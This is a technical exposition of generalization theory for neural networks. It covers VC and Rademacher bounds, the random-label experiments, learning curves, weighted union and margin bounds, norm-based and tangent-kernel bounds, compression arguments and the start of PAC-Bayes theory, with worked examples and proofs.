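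The VC dimension can therefore be far larger than the number of weights. The construction behind the lower bound stores a table of labels in the binary digits of the weights. A first layer selects the weight for the given input, and later layers extract its digits a few at a time. One weight can supply many labels, and a deeper network can extract more digits. If every unit can output only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, depth brings no such gain, and the VC dimension is at most of order W ln W.

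The upper limit also has a version with explicit constants, which we can compute for a real network. One of the networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) takes a 28 × 28 colour image (2,352 numbers) and has three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs each. With a single yes/no output, it has 1,730,561 weights. To compute the limit, we count the weights in each of the four layers together with those in all earlier layers. These counts add up to 6.13 million, and multiplying by a logarithmic factor of 18.8 gives a limit of about 116 million, compared with 50,000 images in the training set.

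The same formula gives about 38 million for a network with only one hidden layer. Yet the network with three hidden layers did slightly better on test images, with 52.4% correct against 50.5%. More generally, Valle-Pérez and Louis report that the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, while the true error of overparameterized networks tends to fall or stay level.

Counting the members of the class gives a tighter bound than the formula in this case. If the computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^(32W) members, so its VC dimension is at most 32W, or 55 million. This is still more than a thousand times the number of images.

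A VC bound is non-vacuous only if the VC dimension is much smaller. In the version derived in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020), it must be below m/(2 ln m), which is about 2,300 for m = 50,000 images. An upper limit of 55 million does not prove that the network exceeds 2,300, because its actual VC dimension could be far below that limit. Showing that it exceeds 2,300 requires evidence for a lower limit, which training on random labels provides.

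### Rademacher complexity

The growth function uses the worst possible set of m inputs, whereas the inputs in the actual sample may leave the class less freedom. Empirical Rademacher complexity takes this into account. Write labels and outputs as +1 and −1, and give each input xᵢ in the sample a random sign σᵢ by flipping a fair coin. Then

R̂_S(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

The average inside the brackets is 1 if h matches all the signs and 0 if it matches half of them. A complexity of 0.4 means the best hypothesis for each set of random signs matches 70% of them on average. A class with one hypothesis has a complexity of 0, and a class that shatters the sample has a complexity of 1.

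With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

ε(h) ≤ ε̂(h) + R̂_S(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

Some authors, including Valle-Pérez and Louis, apply the definition to each hypothesis's mistakes (0 or 1) instead of its outputs. This halves the complexity, so their bound contains 2R where this one contains R̂_S(H).

The proof in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* starts with the largest gap in H, which is a single number for each sample. Changing one example changes each hypothesis's training error, and therefore the largest gap, by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this property, shows that the largest gap exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ/2.

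Symmetrization then bounds the mean of the largest gap. The true error of h is its expected error on a second sample S′, so this mean is at most the mean of the largest difference between a hypothesis's errors on S′ and on S. Exchanging the i-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of the i-th term in that difference but leaves the samples' distribution unchanged. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign without changing the mean. Splitting the difference into its S′ part and its S part gives an upper bound with two equal terms, whose sum is the expected complexity of H over samples.

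The last step replaces this expected complexity, which depends on D, with the complexity on the actual sample. This step uses McDiarmid's inequality again and adds two more square-root terms, which is why the bound contains a factor of 3.

Similar hypotheses add little to the bound because the proof does not take a union bound over hypotheses. We can also bound the complexity by counting labellings. Massart's lemma shows that it is at most √(2 ln K / m) for a class that produces K labellings on the sample. Combined with Sauer's lemma, this gives a margin of 14 points for the linear weather classifier, half the 28 points from the earlier argument.

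On the bit-string problem, the improvement over the VC dimension depends entirely on the inputs. If the 64 strings in the sample are distinct, then for any set of signs H contains a function that matches it, so the capacity term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If the distribution instead produces only four strings, and each appears 16 times in the sample, a function must give the same answer for all 16 copies of a string. It can then do no better than match the majority of their signs. The majority exceeds the minority by 3.14 signs on average, so the capacity term falls to 3.14/16, or about 0.20, while the VC dimension of H is still 128.

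With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the other term in the bound is 0.51, so the total is still 0.71. The true error of a function that fits the sample is zero, because the sample contains every string that can occur.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also cite a lower bound that matches this upper bound up to a constant factor and an additive term of order 1/√m. When the complexity is much larger than 1/√m, the largest gap in H is about the size of the complexity, so no other uniform bound on the gap can improve on the Rademacher bound by more than a constant factor.

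### Why the labels drop out

For yes/no functions and the usual error count, Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs in the sample but not on their labels. If outputs and labels are ±1, the mistake of h on example i is (1 − yᵢh(xᵢ))/2, which is 0 if the label yᵢ and the output agree and 1 if they differ. When we multiply this by a random sign σᵢ and average over the signs, the constant part averages to zero and −σᵢyᵢh(xᵢ)/2 remains. Since −σᵢyᵢ is a fair coin flip whatever yᵢ is, we can replace it with σᵢ, which leaves an expression without labels.

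The capacity term on the 64 strings is therefore 1 whether the labels follow a simple rule or were chosen by coin flips. Norm and margin bounds avoid this problem by using Rademacher complexity only within subclasses, so the value depends on which subclass contains the trained model.

Rademacher complexity can also be estimated by training on random labels, because finding the hypothesis that best matches a set of random signs is the same task as minimizing the training error on those labels. This can be computationally hard for some classes, and a training algorithm may miss the best hypothesis. But if training fits random labels perfectly, the complexity must be close to its maximum.

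### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on standard image classifiers. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, with a random one. They trained several networks on these labels with stochastic gradient descent, using the same settings as for the true labels. They did the same with a larger network, Inception V3, on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for networks trained without explicit regularization, which covers techniques such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) meant to prevent overfitting.

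| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

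The networks fitted random labels almost as well as true ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted images whose pixels were random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still reached zero training error, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

The small Inception network had a generalization gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The hypothesis class and the images were the same both times, so a VC or Rademacher bound has the same value in both cases. That value must be at least 90 points for the bound to be valid with random labels, so the bound can't explain the 14-point gap with true labels. Better proofs of the same kind of bound would not help, because this argument does not depend on the constants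 in the bounds.

The experiment also supplies the missing evidence about VC dimension. If the ten classes are grouped into two sets of five, the random labels become random yes/no labels, and the network with three hidden layers matched all 50,000 of them. By Sauer's lemma, the share of all labellings of m inputs that a class of VC dimension d can produce is at most the probability of getting d or fewer heads in m fair coin flips. For d = 24,000 and m = 50,000, this probability is less than one in 10¹⁸. Unless the random labels happened to be among the few that such a class can produce, the VC dimension is above 24,000, more than ten times the 2,300 below which the bound would start to be informative.

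Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not depend on training: a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2n + k weights can produce any labels on any n distinct inputs of k numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at different points, then places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. The first unit is active from the first point on, the second from the second point on, and so forth. We can therefore set the output weights in order, each correcting the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points. For the CIFAR10 images, this takes about 102,000 weights, a seventeenth as many as the three-layer network has, but it needs a layer of 50,000 units.

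Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularization makes the relevant class smaller than the set of all weight settings. With weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR10 with weight decay, the small Inception and the plain networks with hidden layers fitted random labels perfectly, although the small AlexNet did not. With true labels, removing every regularizer lowered the small Inception's test accuracy only from 89% to 86%, so regularization helps but does not explain why some networks generalize and others do not.

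These results rule out an explanation based on the capacity of the full class, but not bounds that depend on the hypothesis that training returns, the labels, or the algorithm. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) later proved that for some distributions, uniform convergence fails even over the few hypotheses that training tends to return.

The problem also arises with decision trees, which can memorize random data and yet generalize on real data, as Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. People don't find this mysterious, because a tree has to be larger to fit random labels than to fit real ones. The capacity of the class of all trees is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them as the size of the trained tree does.

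### Learning curves and their envelope

The random-label experiments show that uniform bounds are too large for these networks. Bousquet and colleagues raise a different objection, about how fast the bounds shrink.

A learning curve shows how an algorithm's expected error falls as the sample grows, for one fixed distribution. A VC bound has to hold for every distribution, so at each sample size it must cover the worst one, which may change with the sample size. The bound follows the upper envelope of all the learning curves, and individual curves need not have the same shape as the envelope.

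A class of two functions is enough to show this. Suppose they disagree only on a region that contains a fraction p of the inputs. Until an example falls in this region, the algorithm can only guess which function is correct, and if it guesses wrong, its error is p. The chance that m examples all miss the region is (1 − p)^m. If the target is the function the algorithm would not guess, the algorithm's expected error is p(1 − p)^m.

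For any fixed p, the expected error falls exponentially as m grows. With p = 1%, it is 0.37% after 100 examples and 0.00004% after 1,000. But the p that gives the largest expected error depends on m and equals 1/(m + 1). After 1,000 examples this worst p is about 0.1%, and its expected error is 0.037%, almost a thousand times the figure for p = 1%. The largest expected error over all p is roughly 1/(em), so it falls only like 1/m.

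The bit-string problem behaves the same way. Suppose we draw the strings independently and uniformly, and the learner picks a random function that fits the sample. Its expected error is half the probability that a new string was not in the sample, or ½ × (127/128)^m. The expected error halves with every 88 additional examples, while the finite-class bound is 91.7/m. At 917 examples, the bound is 10% and the expected error is 0.04%.

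Bousquet and colleagues studied what rates are possible when the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. In the realizable case, apart from trivial exceptions, they found only three possibilities for the best algorithm for a class: its learning curves fall exponentially for every distribution, like 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. All finite classes are in the first group. Threshold rules on a continuous scale, such as the pressure rule, are in the second. The third group includes the class of all measurable functions on the real line. Some algorithm eventually learns any function in that class, but no guarantee of how soon is possible. The VC dimension does not determine the group, and some classes with infinite VC dimension have exponential learning curves.

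Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended this classification to algorithms that return any hypothesis with the lowest training error. They found four possible rates in the realizable case: exponential, 1/m, (ln m)/m and arbitrarily slow. The (ln m)/m rate contains the same logarithm as the realizable VC bound. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped the assumption of realizability and measured how far the algorithm's error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class. They also found four rates: exponential, slightly slower than exponential, faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow.

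Measured learning curves can also be flatter than the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the error of deep networks often falls like m^(−α) with α well below 1, while the realizable VC bound falls like 1/m. These are consistent because the error can fall at any rate while the bound is above 100%. The 1/m rate limits the curve only when m is comparable to the VC dimension or larger, and these networks train on far fewer examples than that.

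The results for fixed distributions describe learning curves better than a VC bound does, but they do not replace it, because each rate has constants that depend on the distribution. In the two-function example, we would have to know p to say how many examples are enough. Since D is unknown, we can't turn an exponential rate into a numerical guarantee for a particular trained model.

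## Non-uniform bounds: priors over hypotheses, norms and margins

The finite-class bound assigns every hypothesis the same failure probability, δ/|H|. But the union bound only requires these probabilities to add up to at most δ, so we can assign larger ones to some hypotheses and get smaller bounds for them.

### The weighted union bound

Before drawing the sample, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). A hypothesis with true error ε fits m independent examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H that fits the sample has

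ε(h) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

Equal weights of 1/|H| give back the finite-class bound. Unequal weights also work for an infinite class, as long as we can list its members. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proves the agnostic version by doing the same with Hoeffding's inequality:

ε(h) ≤ ε̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

On the bit-string problem, with m = 64 and δ = 0.05, a function with P(h) = 2⁻²⁰ that fits the sample has a true error of at most (13.9 + 3.0)/64, or 0.26. The uniform bound was 1.43. For a function with P(h) = 2⁻¹⁴⁰, the non-uniform bound is 1.56, worse than the uniform bound.

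The bound for a function is below the trivial 50% only if P gives that function a weight of at least 2⁻⁴¹. At most 2⁴¹ functions can have that much weight, about one in 10²⁶ of the functions in H, so the bound is vacuous for nearly all of H whatever P is.

### Choosing the weights

Choosing P is the bet mentioned earlier. Doubling a function's weight under P lowers its bound by (ln 2)/m, or 1.1 percentage points with 64 examples, but the extra weight has to come from other functions.

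One way to choose P is to fix a language for describing functions. Suppose each function has a codeword of zeros and ones, and no codeword is the beginning of another. If we flip a fair coin until the flips spell out a codeword, we get a particular codeword of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). At most one codeword can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and we can use them as weights. The bound then becomes

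ε(h) ≤ ( ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / m,

where ℓ(h) is the length of the description of h in bits.

For the bit strings, we can describe each function in binary. A first digit of 0 means the function is a rule of the form "the answer is yes if bit i is 1", or its opposite. There are 14 such rules, so four more digits are enough to identify one. A first digit of 1 means a complete table of 128 answers follows. A single-bit rule then takes 5 digits, and any other function takes 129. If a single-bit rule fits the sample, its true error is at most 10%. The bound for any other function is 144%, so favoring single-bit rules loosens it by only about one percentage point compared with the uniform bound.

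The best P depends on what the algorithm tends to return. Suppose an algorithm faces many problems, and let Q(h) be the probability that it returns h, averaged over problems and samples. The average of ln(1/P(h)) over its outputs is then −Σ Q(h) ln P(h). Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that this average is smallest when P = Q. This follows from ln x ≤ x − 1, which gives Σ Q(h) ln(P(h)/Q(h)) ≤ Σ P(h) − 1 ≤ 0. The minimum is the entropy of Q, roughly the logarithm of the number of functions the algorithm tends to return.

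This entropy can be large for every algorithm. If all 2¹²⁸ targets are equally likely, a learner that fits its sample must reproduce 64 random labels, so Q has entropy of at least 64 bits. The average bound is then at least (64 ln 2 + 3.0)/64, or 74%, for any P and any such learner. As with the No Free Lunch theorem, a useful guarantee requires some assumption about the problems.

### Adding an assumption about the algorithm

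The weighted bound holds for any algorithm, but it may be too large to be useful. For example, if the target is "yes if the third bit is 1", the unbiased learner will almost certainly return a function with a 129-digit description and a bound of 144%.

Now suppose that the learner always returns the function with the largest P among those that fit. With noiseless labels, the target itself fits the sample, so the returned function has a weight at least as large as the target's. If h* is the target, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

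ε(A(S)) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h*)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

For the third-bit target, this is 10%. With any target of weight 2⁻²⁰, 169 examples guarantee an error of at most 10%, whereas the finite-class bound requires 917. The result is algorithm-dependent because it covers only learners that use P.

We can use the theorem without knowing the target. After training, we can put the weight of the returned function into the original bound, and the result is at least as good as the bound for the target. Knowing something about the target only helps us predict the bound before training.

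### Structural risk minimization

Valle-Pérez and Louis note that a bound that weights each function separately can't account for functions that nearly agree, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can. The weighted bound also requires a countable set of hypotheses, which we don't have if a network's parameters can be any real numbers.

Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik developed, solves both problems by giving weights to subclasses instead. Divide H into subclasses H₁, H₂ and so on, usually nested, and give the i-th a weight P(i). If fᵢ is the capacity in a realizable uniform bound for Hᵢ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in Hᵢ that fits the sample has

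ε(h) ≤ ( ln(1/P(i)) + fᵢ + ln(1/δ) ) / m,

for all i at once. The capacity fᵢ may be a bound on the VC dimension or on the Rademacher complexity of the subclass.

The extra term is usually small. The engineer from earlier measured a norm of 7.3 after training and used the bound for norms up to 8. With weights P(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)), which add up to 1, the eighth subclass adds ln 72, or about 4.3. If the limits are instead 2, 4, 8 and so on, a norm of 1,000 falls in the tenth subclass and adds only ln 110, or about 4.7. Nearly all of the capacity therefore comes from fᵢ.

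SRM is also a learning rule that picks the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and capacity term. In polynomial fitting, for example, Hᵢ might contain the polynomials of degree up to i. A higher degree reduces the training error but increases the capacity term, so the rule often picks an intermediate degree.

In 1998, John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues extended SRM from fixed subclasses to subclasses that depend on the sample. Valle-Pérez and Louis count margin bounds as a special case of this extension. PAC-Bayes bounds go further by replacing the subclasses with distributions over hypotheses.

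### Margins and norms

Many classifiers compute a number h(x) and predict its sign. If the label y is ±1, the margin on the example (x, y) is y·h(x). It is positive if the prediction is right, and large if the prediction is also confident. With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Let ε̂_γ(w) be the share of training examples on which a model with weights w has a margin below γ. Valle-Pérez and Louis give the general form of a margin bound as

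ε(w) ≤ ε̂_γ(w) + c₁ λ(w)/(γ√m) + c₂ √( 2 ln(4/δ) / m ),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and λ(w) is usually some norm of the weights. A larger γ reduces the middle term but leaves more examples below the margin.

For a linear classifier h(x) = w·x, the bound follows from Rademacher complexity. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most Λ and the m training inputs xᵢ have length at most B. For random signs σᵢ, the largest value of (1/m) Σ σᵢ w·xᵢ over w is Λ/m times the length of Σ σᵢxᵢ. When we square that length and average over the signs, the cross terms cancel and leave Σ|xᵢ|², which is at most mB². The complexity is therefore at most ΛB/√m, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

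The proof connects real-valued outputs to classification errors through a loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin γ. This loss lies between the count of mistakes and the count of margins below γ. Its slope has magnitude 1/γ, so it multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ.

Suppose Λ = 10, B = 1, γ = 1 and m = 10,000, and 3% of the examples have a margin below 1. With δ = 0.05, the complexity term adds 20 percentage points and the confidence term adds 4, so the bound is 27%. With these values, the bound is the same whether each example contains ten weather readings or ten million, while the VC dimension grows with the number of readings.

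The norm and the margin have to appear together in the bound. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every margin ten times as large. If the bound contained the margin without the norm, we could make the bound as small as we liked by scaling up the weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this as the reason margin bounds for deep networks also have to divide the margin by a norm.

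### Spectral norms in deep networks

Each layer of a deep network has a weight matrix, whose spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the network's output can change with its input.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used this product in a bound for networks with L layers. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i. For each unit in the layer, take the length of its vector of incoming weights, and let bᵢ be the sum of these lengths. Their spectral complexity is

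R = (s₁ s₂ … s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

If the inputs have length at most B, the gap between the true error and the training margin error is at most of order BR/(γ√m), apart from logarithmic factors and the confidence term. In the theorem, bᵢ can also measure the distance from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the layer's starting weights.

The proof approximates the infinite class of networks with a finite list. For each layer, it takes a finite set of matrices such that every allowed matrix gives nearly the same outputs as one in the set. Each later layer can magnify the remaining differences by at most a factor of its spectral norm. Combining the choices for all layers gives the finite list of networks, and the length of this list bounds the Rademacher complexity.

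The width and depth of the network appear explicitly only in logarithms, but they also affect the norms. Suppose each layer has N units and an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves vector lengths. Each sᵢ is then 1 and each bᵢ is N, so R = L^(3/2) N. For three layers of 512 units, R is 2,660. With 50,000 images and B/γ = 1, which is about as small as it can be, the bound is of order 12, or 1,200%. If the spectral norms are above 1, their product also grows exponentially with depth, so ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, contribute a factor of 1,024.

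Bartlett and colleagues were more interested in whether the measure tracks generalization. They trained a version of AlexNet without regularization on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using both true and random labels. The product of spectral norms and the generalization gap were both larger with random labels, but the product kept growing late in training, after the gap had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed this growth.

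The raw margins were similar for true and random labels. When the margins were divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, those for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR10. CIFAR100, which divides the same kind of images into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels. So the measure distinguishes cases to which VC and Rademacher bounds for the full class give the same value, though its values are too large to guarantee anything.

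Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound by a simpler route. They showed how much noise one can add to the weights before the outputs change by more than a fraction of the margin. A PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy network then gives a bound for the original one. In place of bᵢ, their result uses the Frobenius norm Fᵢ, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Apart from logarithms, its capacity is

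(B/γ) · (s₁ … s_L) · L √N · √( Σ Fᵢ²/sᵢ² ).

They also worked out when the norm bound improves on counting parameters. Ignoring logarithms, the VC capacity of a network with L layers of N units is of order LN. Even if B/γ times the product of spectral norms is only 1, the norm bound is smaller only when F²/s² is below N/L in a typical layer. This ratio is N for an orthogonal matrix and 1 for a rank-one matrix. In a network with ten layers of 512 units, the ratio would have to be below about 51. The norm bound therefore beats the VC bound only when each layer acts mostly along a small fraction of the possible directions.

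### A bound that falls with width

These bounds tend to grow with width, while the error of real networks tends to fall. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) investigated why in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, using networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 units. On CIFAR10, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error, but wider networks still had lower test error.

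They found that the overall norm of the hidden layer eventually grew with width, mostly because the norm of the random starting weights did, while the distance that training moved the weights shrank. They therefore measured how far each hidden unit's incoming weights had moved and how large its outgoing weights were. The main term in their bound comes from multiplying these two quantities for each unit and summing the products, along with a contribution from the starting weights.

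This was the only bound they compared that kept falling as the networks became wider, up to about 100 million parameters. But its capacity was still much larger than the number of training examples, so it was vacuous. They also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class that matches the main term, so a better analysis of the same class would not help much. A tighter result would need more information about which networks training returns. They leave open why training finds networks with small values of these quantities.

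### The tangent-kernel bound

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) answered that question for a special case. The network is very wide, with one hidden layer of ReLUs, small random starting weights and input vectors of length 1. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, to minimize squared error. Each unit's weights then change so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The features of this linear model define a measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel.

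For this network, the similarity of two training inputs is

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

If y is the vector of training labels and **H** is the matrix of these similarities, the true error after enough training is at most

√( 2 yᵀ**H**⁻¹y / m )

plus smaller terms. The proof first shows that gradient descent moves the weights by a total distance of about √(yᵀ**H**⁻¹y). It then bounds the Rademacher complexity of all networks within that distance of the starting weights.

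For example, suppose two inputs are close together, with xᵢ·xⱼ = 0.9. If both are labelled +1, yᵀ**H**⁻¹y is 2.3. If one is labelled +1 and the other −1, it is 17.5, because the weights have to move further to produce different outputs for similar inputs. Random labelling often gives similar inputs different labels. In experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10, Arora and colleagues found that the measure increased with the share of random labels and followed the test error closely.

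Unlike the other norm bounds, this one can be calculated before training, because it needs only the inputs and labels. It also does not depend on width once the network is wide enough. But the convergence theorem behind it requires a width of at least order m⁶, where m is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples that is about 10¹⁸ units, and other factors make it larger.

Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu extended the approach in 2019 to deeper networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that the main term of their bound is below 100% but comes close to it when more than 20% of the labels are random. The term also grows with depth.

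The table compares how the capacities scale, ignoring logarithms. The entries for spectral bounds assume layers of equal size.

| Bound | Width N | Depth L | When we can calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Grows like N | Grows like L | Before seeing the data |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Up to N, through the weight norms | L^(3/2) times the product of spectral norms | After training |
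| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 | Between √N and N | L^(3/2) times the product of spectral norms | After training |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2018 | Fell in experiments | One hidden layer only | After training |
| Arora and colleagues | No growth above a very large width | One hidden layer only | Before training, from the data |

### Where norm bounds stand

In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis knew of no published non-vacuous margin bound for deep networks. All the bounds they reviewed grew with depth, most of them exponentially, and some grew with the number of training examples. This work on margin bounds is now mainly of historical value because it showed that a bound could depend on the labels and on the solution training found, even when the bound was too large to be useful.

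*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still includes the bound with a product of spectral norms in its background. In 2024, Viallard and colleagues instead let the user choose the complexity measure, which can be a norm. Their posterior gives each hypothesis h a probability proportional to e^(−μ(h,S)), where μ is the chosen measure. The main term of the bound compares μ for a hypothesis drawn from the posterior with μ for one drawn from the prior, so we can compute this term for any measure.

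### Wilson's case for simplicity

Some of the most informative recent bounds for large networks are based on description length. Wilson argues that these bounds already explain why overparameterized networks generalize, and that these networks' success was never a reason to rethink generalization theory.

Wilson's central idea is a "soft inductive bias": we keep complicated functions in the class but prefer simpler ones when both fit the data. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each degree. It fits structured data with reasonable curves, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. In another experiment, a polynomial of degree 15 with a similar penalty matched or beat both an unpenalized one and a quadratic on three problems, at every sample size from 10 to 100. Wilson contrasts this approach with the usual application of SRM,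 which trades fit against complexity and often selects a model of medium size.

For neural networks, he measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of a file that stores the trained network gives an upper limit. If the file has C bits, and the architecture and file-reading code are fixed in advance, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. We can use this limit in the agnostic bound, along with the training error. The bound applies to real networks because stored weights have finite precision.

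The file has to be very small for the bound to be useful. Uncompressed, the three-layer network from the random-label experiments takes up 55 million bits, and with 50,000 images the bound on its gap is almost 2,000 percentage points. Compressing the network to 1,000 bytes would reduce the bound to 24 points. If compression changes the network's predictions, we have to measure the training error of the compressed version. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR10.

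A bound of this kind can also distinguish true labels from random ones, which VC and Rademacher bounds failed to do. To memorize random labels from ten classes for 50,000 images, a network must encode about 166,000 bits for all but a tiny share of labellings. The bound on the gap is then at least 107 percentage points, whatever code we use. With true labels, a much shorter description may be enough. Wilson is therefore right that a huge network can be simple under a formal measure, which Zhang and colleagues thought had yet to be found.

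But the bound does not explain why the trained network has a short description. It has one because training tends to return simple functions and simple functions fit real data. Wilson cites evidence for both from Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity in neural networks and in real-world data. He also reports that larger networks often compress better after training, so their bounds can be tighter, but he calls the reason they compress better an open question.

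One possible reason is that solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights take up more of the space of possible weights in larger networks. Such solutions are easier to compress and for training to find. Wilson supports this with an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained with stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that the bias does not come mainly from the optimizer. This would help explain why training finds simple functions, but not why simple functions describe the world well.

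In the bit-string code, for example, we could give the 14 short codewords to 14 functions chosen by coin flips instead of to the single-bit rules. The theorem would still hold, and a learner that preferred those functions would have the same 10% guarantee whenever one of them was the target. The proof gives no reason to expect the target to be a single-bit rule more often than one of the random functions.

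## PAC-Bayes bounds, from small networks to language models

The weighted union bound fails for real-valued parameters, because any smooth prior assigns probability zero to each setting of the parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds solve this problem by bounding the average error of a distribution over hypotheses. David McAllester proved the first of them in the late 1990s, and most of the informative bounds for neural networks build on his approach.

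### The theorem and its proof

Choose a prior P over hypotheses before drawing the sample. After seeing the sample, choose a posterior Q by any method. Let ε(Q) and ε̂(Q) be the true error and the training error, averaged over hypotheses drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ].

It is zero when Q = P and grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses that have little weight under P. For two error rates q and p, the same divergence between coins with those biases is

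kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over samples, for all posteriors Q at once,

kl( ε̂(Q) ‖ ε(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², this implies the simpler version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, attribute to McAllester, with a later improvement by Andreas Maurer:

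ε(Q) ≤ ε̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / 2m ).

The proof begins with an inequality called change of measure. For any function φ of the hypothesis,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^φ(h) ].

To prove it, we subtract KL(Q‖P) from both sides, so the left side becomes the average under Q of ln( e^φ(h) P(h)/Q(h) ). Because the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the average of e^φ(h) P(h)/Q(h) under Q. Q cancels in that average, leaving the average of e^φ(h) under P.

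Now let φ(h) = m · kl( ε̂(h) ‖ ε(h) ). For a hypothesis fixed in advance, Maurer showed that e^φ(h) averages at most 2√m over samples. P does not depend on the sample, so E_P[e^φ(h)] also averages at most 2√m over samples. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. On every other sample, change of measure gives

m · E_Q[ kl( ε̂(h) ‖ ε(h) ) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

Finally, kl is convex, so the kl of the average errors is at most the average kl, and the theorem follows. Outside a single set of unlucky samples, the bound holds for all posteriors Q at once, because we applied Markov's inequality to a quantity that does not depend on Q.

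### What averaging adds to the union bound

If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem becomes a weighted union bound with ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). On the bit-string problem with 64 examples, this substitution adds ln 16, or 2.8, to the capacity. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore also non-uniform, because their value varies with Q.

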